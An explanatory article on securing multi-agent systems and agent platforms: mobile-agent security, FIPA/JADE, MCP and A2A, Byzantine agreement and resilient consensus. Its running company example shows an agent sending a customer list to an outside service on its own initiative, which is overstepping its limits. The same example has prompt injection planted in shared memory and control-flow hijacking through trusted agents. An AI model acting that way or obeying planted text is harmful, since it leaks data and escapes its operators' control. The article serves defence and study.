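# Detecting malicious agents and securing agent platforms in multi-agent systems

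## What are malicious agents, compromised agents and agent platforms?

A software agent is a program that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out with some independence on someone's behalf. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when each has its own address and their outputs can affect one another. Security research on these systems studies how to detect an agent that works against the others, whether it was built to do so or taken over later. It also studies the related problem of how to secure the agent platform, which is the software and infrastructure that runs the agents, names them, carries their messages and gives them access to tools. Researchers took up both problems in the 1990s, when they were worried about programs that travelled from one computer to another. They have returned to them now that large language models drive most new agents.

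### Agents and the teams they form

The concept of an agent is much older than the current products. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains that the fashionable word "agentic" mostly relabels it, and returns to the 1995 definition by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings of an agent as a computing system that sits in an environment and can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. A thermostat meets this definition in a minimal sense, since it reads the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating. Botti says an intelligent agent should also take initiative and interact with other agents.

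*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop of perceiving, deciding and acting in today's agents. A language model now makes the decisions, so an agent can follow a loosely worded request and work out which tools to call. This flexibility creates a security risk, because an agent that takes instructions from ordinary text can also take them from text that an attacker wrote.

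*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of language-model teams, defines a multi-agent system as one with at least two separately addressable participants that affect one another through messages, shared state, collective decisions or delegated actions. Delegation means passing on a task together with some authority to carry it out. The participants may all run on the same model. A single program that plans, criticises and verifies its own work is not a multi-agent system if all the steps stay within one participant.

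A company might run a team of four language-model agents. The planner splits requests from staff into tasks and assigns them. The researcher reads web pages and documents. The coder writes scripts and runs them on the company's files. The mailer can send email from the company's account. All four read and write to a shared memory of notes, summaries and unfinished results. Suppose an employee asks the team to send the finance department a comparison of supplier prices. The researcher collects the prices and saves them in the shared memory, the coder turns them into a table, and the mailer sends the table without seeing the web pages the prices came from.

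### The platform underneath

The classic description of an agent platform comes from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit organisation founded in 1996. FIPA's agents are all software, despite the word "physical" in its name. FIPA (2001), its specification for agent management, divides the work of a platform among three services.

Each platform has exactly one agent management system, which is the authority on that platform. Every agent must register with it to get a valid identifier and permission to use the platform's message service. The management system can create, suspend and terminate agents. FIPA distinguished a request to quit, which an agent may ignore, from a command to destroy the agent, which it cannot ignore.

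The directory facilitator works like the yellow pages, where agents list the services they offer and search for services from other agents. FIPA called it the "trusted, benign custodian" of the directory, but warned that it "cannot guarantee the validity or accuracy" of what agents register there. The message transport service delivers messages between agents on the same platform or on different ones. FIPA also let agents bypass this service and exchange messages directly by any means they supported.

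On such a platform, the management system would give the mailer its name, the directory would list the mailer under "sends email", and the transport service would carry the planner's requests to it. If a stranger managed to register a second agent under the same heading, the planner could not tell from the directory which of the two to trust. FIPA drafted a separate security specification in 1998 but later declared it obsolete.

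FIPA's standards never reached the scale of the open web. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) argue that this was mainly because agents of the time lacked the general reasoning ability to make such elaborate standards worth adopting. The jobs still exist under new names. An orchestrator, the component that assigns tasks and decides what happens next, now does much of the management system's work. In the example, the planner assigns tasks, and the application that hosts the four agents starts and stops them.

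Agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host application opens a separate connection to each tool server, enforces security policy and handles user consent. The host keeps the full conversation, and a server should not be able to read it or see into other servers. MCP is now widely used, with close to half a billion downloads of its main software kits a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

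A2A (Agent2Agent) connects one agent to another. Google launched it in April 2025, its first stable version followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Each agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Other agents fetch the card from a fixed address on the owner's domain or look it up in a registry, the modern equivalent of FIPA's directory. As of June 2025, A2A's discovery guide prescribed no standard interface for registries. Since March 2026, owners have been able to sign their cards cryptographically. A signature helps a client check whose card it is reading but, like a FIPA listing, doesn't show that the agent does what is described.

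A FIPA platform had a single manager that could destroy any agent on it. But a team that works over A2A can include agents that other companies run on their own machines. The client can ask such an agent to cancel a task, but the agent stays under its owner's control.

### Four kinds of bad member

On Tuesday the mailer sends the company's customer list to an address outside the company. According to the logs, the coder attached the file and supplied the address. At least four explanations fit these events.

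The coder may be faulty. Its script picked the wrong file from a folder of files with similar names, and an old test address was still in the shared memory. The company should fix the script, delete the old address and add a test.

The coder could instead be malicious, meaning an adversary built or instructed it to harm the system it belongs to. Suppose the company rented it from a supplier who designed it to do honest work until it came across a customer list. Fixing the script would not help, so the company has to remove the agent, cut off the supplier and recheck all the code the agent has delivered.

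The coder may also be compromised, meaning that it began honest and now serves an adversary. On Monday the researcher summarised a web page with a buried instruction for any reader to send customer records to a certain address for "price verification". The instruction went into the shared memory with the summary, and the coder followed it. If the company swaps the coder for a fresh copy, the copy will read the same memory and may well do the same. Someone has to find the planted text and every note that other agents derived from it.

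In the last explanation, the coder took an uninstructed action, one outside its task that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. An employee wanted the customer list in a file format that the coder had no tool to produce, so the coder had the file mailed to a free online conversion service. The company needs narrower permissions, clearer limits on the task or a different model, because there is no adversary to exclude or planted text to delete. A fresh copy of the same model might do the same thing if it met the same obstacle.

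A faulty agent attempts its task and gets it wrong, whereas an uninstructed action falls outside the task. The two are hard to tell apart, especially when the request was vague.

All four cases look identical to the mailer, which receives a well-formed request from a registered agent about a file that the coder is allowed to open. An outside observer who sees only the messages can't tell the cases apart either, and the messages are normally all that can be seen of agents from other companies. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The client gets the agent's card, a task number and the states that the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

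Telling the cases apart therefore requires other evidence. Provenance, a record of where data came from and what it passed through, would link the address to the web page in the compromised case. Rerunning the coder with a clean memory would also help, because a compromised coder should then work correctly, while one with a broken script should repeat its mistake. The malicious coder is harder to identify, because an adversary who expects a test can build an agent that passes it.

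### Where the adversary stands

Yang and colleagues sort attackers by where they start. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, such as the web page that the researcher read. A user-level adversary works through the authorised interface. For example, a dishonest employee could ask the planner for the customer list, all at once or in innocent-looking pieces. A member adversary controls one or more of the agents, as the coder's supplier does in the malicious case. An infrastructure adversary controls something the agents share, such as the coordinator, the message router, the memory or the monitoring. An attacker with write access to the shared memory could change an address after the planner saves it and before the mailer reads it, even though all four agents do their jobs correctly.

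Yang and colleagues point out that attackers in the same position can have different abilities. For example, one member adversary may be able to reroute messages or bring in new members while another cannot. A malicious agent is a member adversary, but an attacker in any of the four positions can compromise an agent, including a malicious member that passes instructions to its neighbours. The four positions do not cover the faulty coder or the coder that used the conversion service, because nobody attacked them. Member adversaries are among the most common settings in the 44 benchmarks and evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, so the published evidence is weighted towards that position.

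Outsiders typically compromise an honest agent through prompt injection, which means placing text where a language model will read it and treat it as an instruction. This works because the model receives instructions and other content in the same form and can't reliably tell them apart. In a multi-agent system, the agent that reads the text may not be the one that does the damage. Yang and colleagues describe an attack called control-flow hijacking, in which outside content passes through trusted agents until it reaches one with the privileges the attacker wants, such as a coder or an emailer. Each step can look valid because the research agent is allowed to read the page, the intermediate task seems reasonable, and the final request comes from a proper sender. The violation becomes clear only to someone who traces the request's origin and authority along the whole chain.

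Byzantine behaviour is a term from distributed computing. A Byzantine member may behave in any way at all, including telling different peers different things. The coder might report to the planner that its tests passed and to the mailer that they failed. The term carries no assumption about motive, so it covers all four explanations of Tuesday's mail. The classical guarantee that honest members can still reach agreement requires

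f < n/3,

where n is the number of members and f the number of Byzantine ones. A team of four can withstand one Byzantine member but not two, and three in a team of seven are already too many. The guarantee concerns decisions that the group takes together, so it offers no protection against a mailer that can send messages on its own. It also presupposes that someone can count the members. A Sybil attack, in which one party enters a system under many identities, undermines exactly that.

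### Finding a bad agent and limiting every agent

One defense is detection, in which a defender tries to work out which member is bad and then isolates or removes it. A defender can also restrict what every member can do, good or bad. The basic tool for this is a reference monitor, a component that every relevant action must pass through and that permits or refuses the action according to a policy. On Tuesday, a short policy that no file from the customer folder leaves the company without a person's approval would have stopped the mail under all four explanations, without anyone needing to know which one was true.

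Yang and colleagues classify detection and enforcement separately, and the two fail in different ways. A detector can assess only the activity its records cover, and only if nobody has tampered with those records. Enforcement works only if identities are genuine, handoffs pass through the monitor, and the origin and purpose of a request are preserved at each handoff. For example, the coder can bypass a rule about email attachments if it can open its own network connection.

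Limits also don't stop an agent from doing harm within its permissions. Suppose the coder quietly alters a few prices in the table for the finance department. It needs write access to that table to do its job, so no rule about attachments will catch it, and someone has to notice that the figures are wrong. Detection often comes after the damage. Terminating the coder on Wednesday would not recall Tuesday's mail or remove what the coder left in the shared memory. Yang and colleagues write that "Containment is not recovery". Recovery means tracing those entries and whatever the other agents made from them, revoking any access the coder passed on, and checking that the repair worked. In the research they surveyed, recovery gets less direct testing than prevention or containment.

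## How did mobile-agent research protect platforms and agents from each other?

A mobile agent is a program that can suspend itself on one computer, travel to another with its code and state, and resume there. In the 1990s, a company might have sent one out to compare supplier prices. The agent would leave the company's computer, visit each supplier's machine in turn, and carry the quotes with it until it returned. Its state is whatever it has accumulated while running, which in this example includes the quotes so far, the most the company will pay, and the point in the program where it stopped.

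A mobile agent could travel to a large store of data, which avoided sending the data across a slow network, and it could keep working after its owner disconnected. But the platform's operator had to run a stranger's code, and the agent had to run on a machine that the operator controlled.

*Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999) examines the risks that agents and platforms pose to each other. Written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-19, it is an early example of a standards body addressing agent security. NIST withdrew the guide in August 2018 because technology had become much more complex than Jansen and Karygiannis had assumed, but its classification of threats is still useful.

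### Who can attack whom

Jansen and Karygiannis sort threats by attacker and target. An agent can attack the platform that hosts it by posing as an authorised agent, reading data that others left in a cache, or using so much processor time that others cannot run. A programming error can do the same damage.

Agents on one platform can also attack each other. One might pose as a well-known vendor and ask for credit card numbers. Another might flood a rival with messages, which costs the victim money if the platform charges for processor time. An agent can deny that a deal took place. The platform can't prevent that, but it can keep records that help settle the dispute.

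A platform is well placed to attack the agents it hosts because it executes their instructions. Its operator can watch every instruction and read any data that an agent carries unencrypted. In the price example, the second supplier could read the first supplier's quote and undercut it slightly, raise that quote, find out the company's spending limit, or delete the agent.

The remaining class covers outsiders who attack the platform, including agents and platforms elsewhere on the network. For instance, someone who intercepts an agent's buy order can resend it several times, so the agent buys more than its owner intended.

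Most agent systems of the time assumed that the agent's home platform was trustworthy, that other trusted platforms had no exploitable flaws, and that there was a public key infrastructure, a system for certifying which cryptographic key belongs to whom. The defenses below can fail if any of these assumptions is false.

### Protecting the platform

The most direct protection is sandboxing, which confines each agent. One version rewrites the agent's machine code before running it, so that the agent can access only its own area of memory. Another runs the agent in an interpreter that refuses dangerous commands or makes them safe. Java verified downloaded code before running it, kept untrusted code in a separate name space, and passed every request for a system resource through a security manager, which served as a reference monitor. Jansen and Karygiannis require a reference monitor to be impossible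 to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to analyse and test.

A sandbox without holes stops an agent from reaching anything outside it, but doesn't prevent the agent from misusing the access it has. Java in 1999 also had no way to cap the memory or processor time of a single thread, so an agent could obey every access rule and still bring the machine to a halt.

To sign code, the signer computes a short fingerprint of it and encrypts that fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the code and whether it has changed since. The signature doesn't show what the code will do, and its meaning depends on the signer, who may be the author, the user on whose authority the agent acts, or someone who has reviewed the program. Jansen and Karygiannis warned that many users of Microsoft's Authenticode, a signing system for web software, had come to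 treat a signature as a reason to trust the software, with potentially "disastrous consequences". They preferred an independent review before signing, but conceded that good reviews were hard to get in time.

An author's signature on the code also doesn't cover the state that the agent picks up as it travels. State appraisal tries to fill this gap. The author and the owner each write functions that check the agent's state on arrival, and the platform uses the results to decide which privileges to grant. For the price agent, a function might check that the spending limit is still 10,000 dollars and that the number of quotes matches the number of stops. An agent that fails such a check could get no privileges. But if a dishonest supplier changes a rival's quote from 90 to 110 dollars, the agent still passes, because the limit and the number of quotes are correct. According to Jansen and Karygiannis,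 the technique's developers acknowledged that deceptive results can't always be told apart from normal ones.

A path history is a record of the platforms an agent has visited. Each platform adds a signed entry naming itself and the next platform, and the signature also covers the previous entry, so later tampering is detectable. A platform can then refuse an agent that has passed through one it distrusts. The record proves the agent's route but not what happened at each stop. It mainly deters misconduct, because a platform can't later deny its own entry. Checking the history takes longer as the route grows.

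Proof-carrying code gives the strongest guarantee of the group. The platform publishes a safety policy, and the agent's author supplies a formal proof that the code satisfies it. The platform checks the proof against the code, which is much easier than finding the proof, and can then run the agent without further checks. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program still satisfies the policy. Early work had demonstrated the method for memory safety and suggested that it could extend to limits on resource use. However, authors needed automated help to produce the proofs, which could become very large, and the method tied each proof to a particular kind of machine. A proof also covers only the stated policy, so an agent proven to be memory-safe could still lie to other agents.

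How much authority an agent should have is a separate question. In *Privilege Management of Mobile Agents*, Jansen and Karygiannis (2000) proposed a signed "passport", separate from the agent, that lists its privileges. The hard part, as they had noted in their 1999 guide, was finding a notation that was machine-readable, expressive enough for real policies and usable by ordinary people.

### Protecting the agent from its host

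Researchers found it much harder to protect the agent than the platform. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle wrote in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?* that untrusted hosts appear to be the most difficult security problem that mobile agents raise. A platform can refuse an agent's request, but an agent has no comparable power over the machine that runs it. Most defenses for agents therefore aim to detect tampering after it happens.

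The simplest precautions limit where the agent goes or what it carries. An owner can restrict it to platforms known in advance, or make it return to a trusted central machine after every stop. Jansen and Karygiannis also suggest splitting the work between two agents, so that losing the one that travels does little harm. A "window shopping" agent travels and collects prices but cannot spend money, while another agent stays at home with the signing key and completes the purchase.

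Several schemes protect the results an agent has already collected. In one, the agent carries a list of secret keys. At each stop it uses one key to compute a checksum over the new quote, then destroys the key before leaving. A supplier further along the route can't alter an earlier quote without being caught, because the agent no longer carries the key needed to produce a matching checksum. But a malicious supplier can copy the unused keys during the agent's visit, and the entries made with those keys can then be rewritten if the agent later returns or reaches a conspirator. Günter Karjoth and his colleagues improved on this with a chain in which each platform signs an entry linked to all the earlier ones and to the identity of the next stop.

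These schemes protect quotes after the agent has stored them, but the host can still interfere with the program while it runs. *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 1998) addressed this with execution traces. As Jansen and Karygiannis describe the technique, the host logs which statements the agent executes and signs the entries that depend on information from outside the agent, such as a price from the host's database. When the agent leaves, the host keeps the log and hands over a cryptographic fingerprint of it. If the owner later finds the results suspicious, she requests the log, checks it against the fingerprint, and reruns the program with the recorded inputs. She can tell that the host interfered if a logged step doesn't follow from the code and the inputs.

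The logs could be very large, and the method had trouble with agents that run several threads at once. More seriously, nobody checks the logs until someone becomes suspicious. A host can also give the agent a false price and sign it, and the log will still be consistent because the agent processed that price correctly.

Hohl (1999) adapted the idea in *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* by comparing the agent's state with the state that an honest host would have produced. Tan and Moreau (2002) adapted it in *Certificates for Mobile Code Security* by having a trusted verification server do the checking instead of the owner's platform. Another approach sent out several copies of the agent and let the platforms at each stage discard copies that disagreed with the rest. This tolerates some malicious hosts as long as most are honest.

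Trusted hardware aims to prevent tampering and spying. The host installs a tamper-resistant processor containing a private key that the host can't extract. The owner encrypts the agent so that only this processor can decrypt and run it. The host sees the inputs and outputs but not the computation, though it can still switch the device off or supply it with false data. The owner must now trust the manufacturer to have built the device properly and not to have kept a copy of the key. Trusted hardware thus changes whom the owner has to trust. Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán complained in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* that papers on secure systems hardly ever define trust clearly and leave readers to their intuition.

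### Computing with encrypted functions

In *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, Sander and Tschudin (1998) looked for a software-only way to have a host run a program correctly without learning what function it computes.

Suppose the company scores each supplier with the secret formula f(x) = 3x + 2, where x is a number that the supplier holds. The company doesn't want suppliers to learn the coefficients 3 and 2. It encrypts them with an additively homomorphic scheme, which lets anyone combine two encrypted numbers into an encryption of their sum without decrypting either. Write E(a) for the encryption of a, and ⊕ for the combining operation, so that

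E(a) ⊕ E(b) = E(a + b).

The agent carries E(3) and E(2) to a supplier whose number is x = 4. The supplier's machine multiplies the encrypted 3 by 4 by adding it up four times:

E(3) ⊕ E(3) ⊕ E(3) ⊕ E(3) = E(12).

It then adds the encrypted constant:

E(12) ⊕ E(2) = E(14).

The agent carries E(14) back to the company, which decrypts it to get 14, which is 3 × 4 + 2. The supplier has done the arithmetic without seeing the 3, the 2 or the 14.

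The supplier's input, however, isn't hidden from the company, which knows its own formula and can work out that x = (14 − 2)/3 = 4. Encryption also doesn't stop the supplier from cheating. It could run the calculation with x = 3 and return E(11), and the company couldn't tell. Jansen and Karygiannis add that the technique doesn't stop a host from refusing to run the agent, replaying it, or experimenting with it. If a supplier could learn that the results for x = 0 and x = 1 are 2 and 5, it could work out both coefficients. The results are encrypted, but the supplier might learn something about them from whether an order follows.

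The same method works for any polynomial in x, because the supplier knows x and can compute its powers before using the encrypted coefficients. But most agents need more than polynomials. For example, "Buy if the price is below 20" requires a comparison followed by a choice. Jansen and Karygiannis thought the main difficulty was finding schemes that could transform arbitrary functions.

The most attractive use was digital signing. If the hidden function contains the owner's signing key, the agent can sign a contract on a supplier's machine without revealing the key. But the supplier could also run the function on any other contract. The function therefore has to be undetachable, meaning that nobody can separate it from the conditions the owner set, such as a maximum price. Sander and Tschudin left open whether such signatures were possible. *Secure Transactions with Mobile Agents in Hostile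 Environments* (2000) later gave a construction based on RSA, a standard public-key method.

### What FIPA specified and JADE enforced

These techniques came mostly from individual research groups, and a supplier could use them only if its platform and the visiting agents supported the same ones. FIPA was the obvious body to standardise them, but its security specification (FIPA, 1998) is now obsolete and was never replaced. Poslad and Calisti describe the specification in *Towards improved trust and security in FIPA agent platforms*. A sender could set fields on a message's envelope, which holds the delivery details, to request confidentiality or protection against alteration. The agent management system would authenticate agents with public and private keys, and a new component, the agent platform security manager, would manage security policy. No FIPA-based system was reported to use this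 model.

Poslad and Calisti also described the field's arguments for leaving security out of the standard. Some people thought it was too complex for agent developers, and others thought it belonged in the underlying infrastructure or differed too much between applications. Many early systems also ran on internal company networks, where the agents were supposed to cooperate. Poslad and Calisti accepted some of these arguments but pointed to the consequences. Because the standard didn't require authentication, an agent could wait for another to crash and take over its identity before it recovered. Without a quota, a provider could also clog the directory with an enormous description of its services.

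Later FIPA specifications offered very little security. In *Securing FIPA agent communication*, Borselius and Mitchell found that the message format's only security feature was an optional envelope field called "encrypted". The field relied on RFC 822, an early standard for the format of internet email, which the leading platforms didn't support. The format also had no way to check that a message was unaltered or came from the stated sender. Borselius and Mitchell proposed wrapping agent messages in OpenPGP, an existing standard for secure email, but this left open who should hold the keys, and if the platform holds them, the agent has to trust its host again.

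JADE, a widely used framework for building FIPA-compliant agents in Java, went further than the standard. *Multi-User and Security Support for Multi-Agent Systems* (Poggi, Rimassa and Tomaiuolo) described early work on its security features, which became an add-on called JADE-S. *Security for a Multi-Agent System based on JADE* (Vila, Schuster and Riera, 2007) tested version 2 of the add-on on a classroom system at the University of Santiago de Compostela. In this version, every agent belonged to a user who had logged in with a password. A policy file listed what each user's agents could do, such as create or kill other agents or send messages, and JADE-S blocked everything else. Each agent also had its own keys for signing and encrypting messages.

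Vila and colleagues recorded the network traffic and found users' passwords in plain text, because JADE-S encrypted messages between agents but not the commands that managed the platform, including the login. The permissions were also too coarse. An agent that could send messages to the directory could use all of the directory's functions, including registering and removing services.

To fix the permissions, Vila and colleagues added a mediator between the users' agents and the services. Students' and teachers' agents could write only to the mediator, which looked up the sender's group and either forwarded the request or rejected it. They also encrypted the connections between machines and moved the passwords to a separate server. Their design assumed that users might rewrite the agents on their own devices, while the university's agents ran on machines it controlled. It didn't cover agents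 that visit a stranger's machine. A complete solution for those seemed impossible to Vila and colleagues without trusted hardware. Some JADE developers did experiment with ways to protect such agents. *Secure Mobile Agents in JADE* (Librizzi, 2006) presented SAgent, a framework that offered encrypted circuits, homomorphic encryption or trusted hardware.

### Why mobile agents did not catch on

Jansen and Karygiannis named security as one of the main obstacles to the adoption of mobile agents. Almost a decade later, Garrigues, Robles and Borrell (2008) wrote that security issues had hampered their adoption, and that the unsolved issues mostly concerned malicious platforms. All of these researchers worked on security, so they may have given it too much weight.

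Details in the NIST guide support a less direct explanation, which is that the protections cancelled out the benefits. Encrypting and decrypting an agent at every hop takes time. If agents must return to a central server between stops, they are all stranded when that server fails. An agent also can't safely carry its private key, so it can't finish a job that needs a signature without contacting a trusted machine, and in an auction the other bidders won't wait for that.

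Remote requests were also simpler than mobile agents and good enough for many tasks, and they spared the data's owner from running foreign code. Jansen and Karygiannis give the example of the NASDAQ stock exchange, whose website let anyone request a share price through a fixed form. Such a query carries little risk because the form limits what it can contain. Someone with a secret method for analysing the whole database would benefit from sending an agent, but the administrator would have good reason not to run it. Poor development tools and immature standards also held mobile agents back.

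### Language-model agents on someone else's machines

Today's language-model agents seldom move between hosts while running, but many run on infrastructure that their users don't control. Suppose the company from the earlier example rents the machines for its four agents and their shared memory from an outside provider. The provider is then in the position of the host in the NIST guide, and the company sees only the agents' output. Unless something shields the computation, a dishonest provider or an intruder in its systems could read the supplier prices, copy the mailer's password, alter a note in the memory or replace the model with a cheaper one.

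The gap between code and state is wider in language-model agents than in mobile agents. A language-model agent's state includes its instructions, conversation and notes, all of which affect what it does next. An attacker can redirect the agent by adding one sentence to its notes, and every signature on its code will stay valid. State appraisal checks the state against rules that a harmful change would break. It offers little help here because such rules are very hard to write for ordinary English, even though they are easy to write for something like a spending limit.

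To check an execution trace, the owner has to repeat the computation. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second run can differ from an honest first one. The owner would need a record of the random choices and a copy of the same model, which many providers don't release. Even an exact repetition would only show that the model responded correctly to its inputs, which a dishonest host also controls.

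The opposite danger, an agent that attacks its platform, also remains whenever a provider runs code that a customer's agent wrote. The older methods carry over better to this problem, because a sandbox confines a program the same way whether a person or a model wrote it.

Jansen and Karygiannis's window-shopping arrangement needs no new cryptography. The company can let the rented agents read web pages and compare prices while it keeps the mailer's password and the power to pay on its own machines. A dishonest provider could still falsify the comparison, but it couldn't send mail or money in the company's name unless those machines accepted its request. The drawback, as with mobile agents in 1999, is that the rented agents can't complete a purchase while the company's machines are offline.

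## How can a network of agents cope with members that send false values?

The window-shopping arrangement stops a rented agent from spending the company's money, but the agent can still report a false price. The company could send out several agents and compare their reports. It would then need a way to settle disagreements, and if the agents settle them among themselves, any dishonest agent takes part too. Researchers in distributed computing and control theory studied this problem long before language models, mostly for processors, sensors and robots that exchange numbers.

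### Three parties and one traitor

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

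With one commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor makes it impossible to guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that they act alike. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because his commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully reports his order. The first lieutenant has received the same two messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must follow the order he received directly, so he retreats, and the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

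For larger groups, the limit is the earlier bound f < n/3, or equivalently n ≥ 3f + 1. For example, suppose some method let seven agents cope with three traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two or three of the seven agents. A single traitor among the generals would control at most three parts, which the method can handle. The three generals could then reach agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible, so the method can't exist. Lamport and colleagues also showed that approximate agreement, such as getting the generals to attack within ten minutes of each other, is just as hard.

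Four generals can cope with one traitor among them. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they reach the same decision. With more traitors, the lieutenants also have to relay what others relayed to them, and the number of messages grows quickly. Distributing one order takes 9 messages among four generals, but 156 among seven generals guarding against two traitors.

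### What signatures change

The traitors in these examples succeed because they can misreport what someone else said. Unforgeable signatures prevent this. A lieutenant can no longer invent an order from the commander, and the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs two different orders by comparing them. Three generals can then cope with one traitor among them, and Lamport and colleagues give a method that works for any number of traitors.

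Signatures ensure that the honest members have the same information, but not that the information is true. Suppose seven agents each sign a report of the same supplier's price, and three of them lie. The four honest agents can make sure they all have the same seven reports, and the true price wins because a majority of the reports give it. If four agents lie, the three honest ones will still agree with each other, but possibly on a false price.

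Voting also relies on honest members giving the same answer. Lamport and colleagues state this assumption for processors that repeat the same calculation. Honest price agents could give different answers if the supplier quoted different prices to different visitors. Even their algorithm without signatures assumes that a receiver knows who sent each message and notices when one is missing. A FIPA platform that didn't authenticate its agents couldn't guarantee that receivers know who sent each message.

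### Filtering out extreme values

A group can tolerate a bad member without knowing which one it is. *Security of Multi-Agent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Owoputi and Ray, 2022) therefore lists resiliency separately from detection in its survey of defenses. It associates resiliency with reputation, which gives more weight to peers with a good record. Another approach uses only the values received in the current round.

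Some networks of agents agree on a number by repeated averaging, such as robots choosing a common speed. In each round, every agent replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. This works well if every agent follows the rule, but Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010) showed in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* that a single agent that keeps repeating one number can make the whole network converge to that number.

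LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues studied W-MSR (Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), a filter against false values, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013). Each agent assumes that at most F of its neighbours send false values. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest values below its own, then averages the remaining values with its own.

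Suppose F = 1 and an agent that holds 10 receives 8, 11, 12 and 100. It drops 8 and 100, then averages 10, 11 and 12 with equal weights to get 11. A plain average of all five numbers would be 28.2. If the neighbour that sent 100 was lying, it gained nothing by exaggerating, because sending 12 would also have given 11. Whatever number that neighbour sends, the result stays between about 9.7 and 11.

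The filter works because a false value can survive only if an honest one is at least as extreme. If the agent keeps a false value above its own, it has discarded F values that are at least as high. At most F neighbours are dishonest, and one of them sent the value that survived, so at least one of the discarded values came from an honest neighbour. Dishonest neighbours can therefore shift the result within the range of honest values, but not outside it.

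In this example, the agent also discarded an honest 8 and never found out which member sent the false value. It would have discarded the 100 even if that had been a correct reading from the only thermometer near a fire. W-MSR suits groups whose honest members hold roughly similar values and can accept any value in that range.

Staying in the honest range doesn't guarantee agreement. For example, a network might have two groups of four agents, with each agent linked to everyone in its own group and to one agent in the other. If one group holds 0, the other holds 10, and F = 1, every agent discards the single differing value it receives, so the groups never move closer, even though no agent sends false values.

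A condition called robustness rules this out. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, either every agent in one of the groups has at least r neighbours outside its own group, or at least s agents across the two groups do. Suppose that at most F agents in the whole network are bad and that each sends the same value to all its neighbours. W-MSR is then certain to bring the honest agents to agreement if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. If every agent can instead have up to F bad neighbours, (2F + 1, 1)-robustness is sufficient.

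In a network where every agent hears every other, the first condition reduces to n ≥ 2F + 1. Seven agents can then tolerate three liars, one more than the Byzantine bound allows, because these liars must send every neighbour the same value. That restriction is realistic for a radio broadcast that everyone receives, but not for private messages between software agents. LeBlanc and colleagues otherwise assume strong attackers, who know the whole network and what the other agents intend to do.

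### Working out who is lying

To identify the bad members, Pasqualetti and colleagues used an observer, a tool from control theory that reconstructs the hidden parts of a system from the parts that can be measured. In their main method, every agent knows which agents are linked and how each should weight the numbers it receives, so it can calculate what its neighbours should report and compare this with what they do report.

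Suppose agent B has to average its own value of 10 with its neighbours' values of 8 and 12. Its next report should be 10. If it reports 14, the difference between report and prediction, called the residual, is 4. The agent checking B usually can't hear all of B's neighbours, so it has to infer the missing values from how the reports it does hear change over time.

Whether this inference can succeed depends on the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would cut the network in two. If every path between the observer and some distant part of the network passes through at least one of k colluding liars, they can invent a consistent history for that part without the observer noticing. Detecting the deception therefore requires a connectivity of at least k + 1.

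Identifying which agents are malicious is harder. To identify k colluding attackers, the network needs a connectivity of at least 2k + 1. Suppose only 2k agents separate the observer from the rest of the network. If half of them report one version of what is happening there and half report another, the observer can't tell which half is lying. For k agents with uncoordinated faults, a connectivity of k + 1 is enough, because random errors almost never match a consistent alternative history. Both thresholds hold for almost every choice of averaging weights.

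The network of two groups of four has a connectivity of four. Identifying one attacker requires a connectivity of three, so an observer in this network can do it, even though W-MSR with F = 1 can't bring the same network to agreement. Identification depends on separate paths for information to travel, while W-MSR needs agents to receive values directly from enough agents outside their group.

The full method requires a lot of computation. Each agent sets up filters for every group of k + 1 suspects. When a group includes all the culprits, only the residuals of its innocent members settle to zero. An agent has 15 groups to check in a network of seven with one culprit, and 18,424 in a network of fifty with two. Pasqualetti and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation, for networks made up of loosely linked clusters. In this version, an agent needs to know only its own cluster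 but can miss deviations below a threshold.

Even the full method can't detect a false starting value. If B starts at 14 instead of 10 and then follows the rule, it behaves exactly like an honest agent that started at 14. The lie shifts the final result by a fixed amount, and other agents can catch it only if they know which starting values are plausible. This limits the method's usefulness for the price agents, whose likely lie is a wrong starting price. Like the robustness condition for W-MSR, the method also assumes that each agent sends the same value to all its neighbours.

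### Learning what normal behaviour looks like

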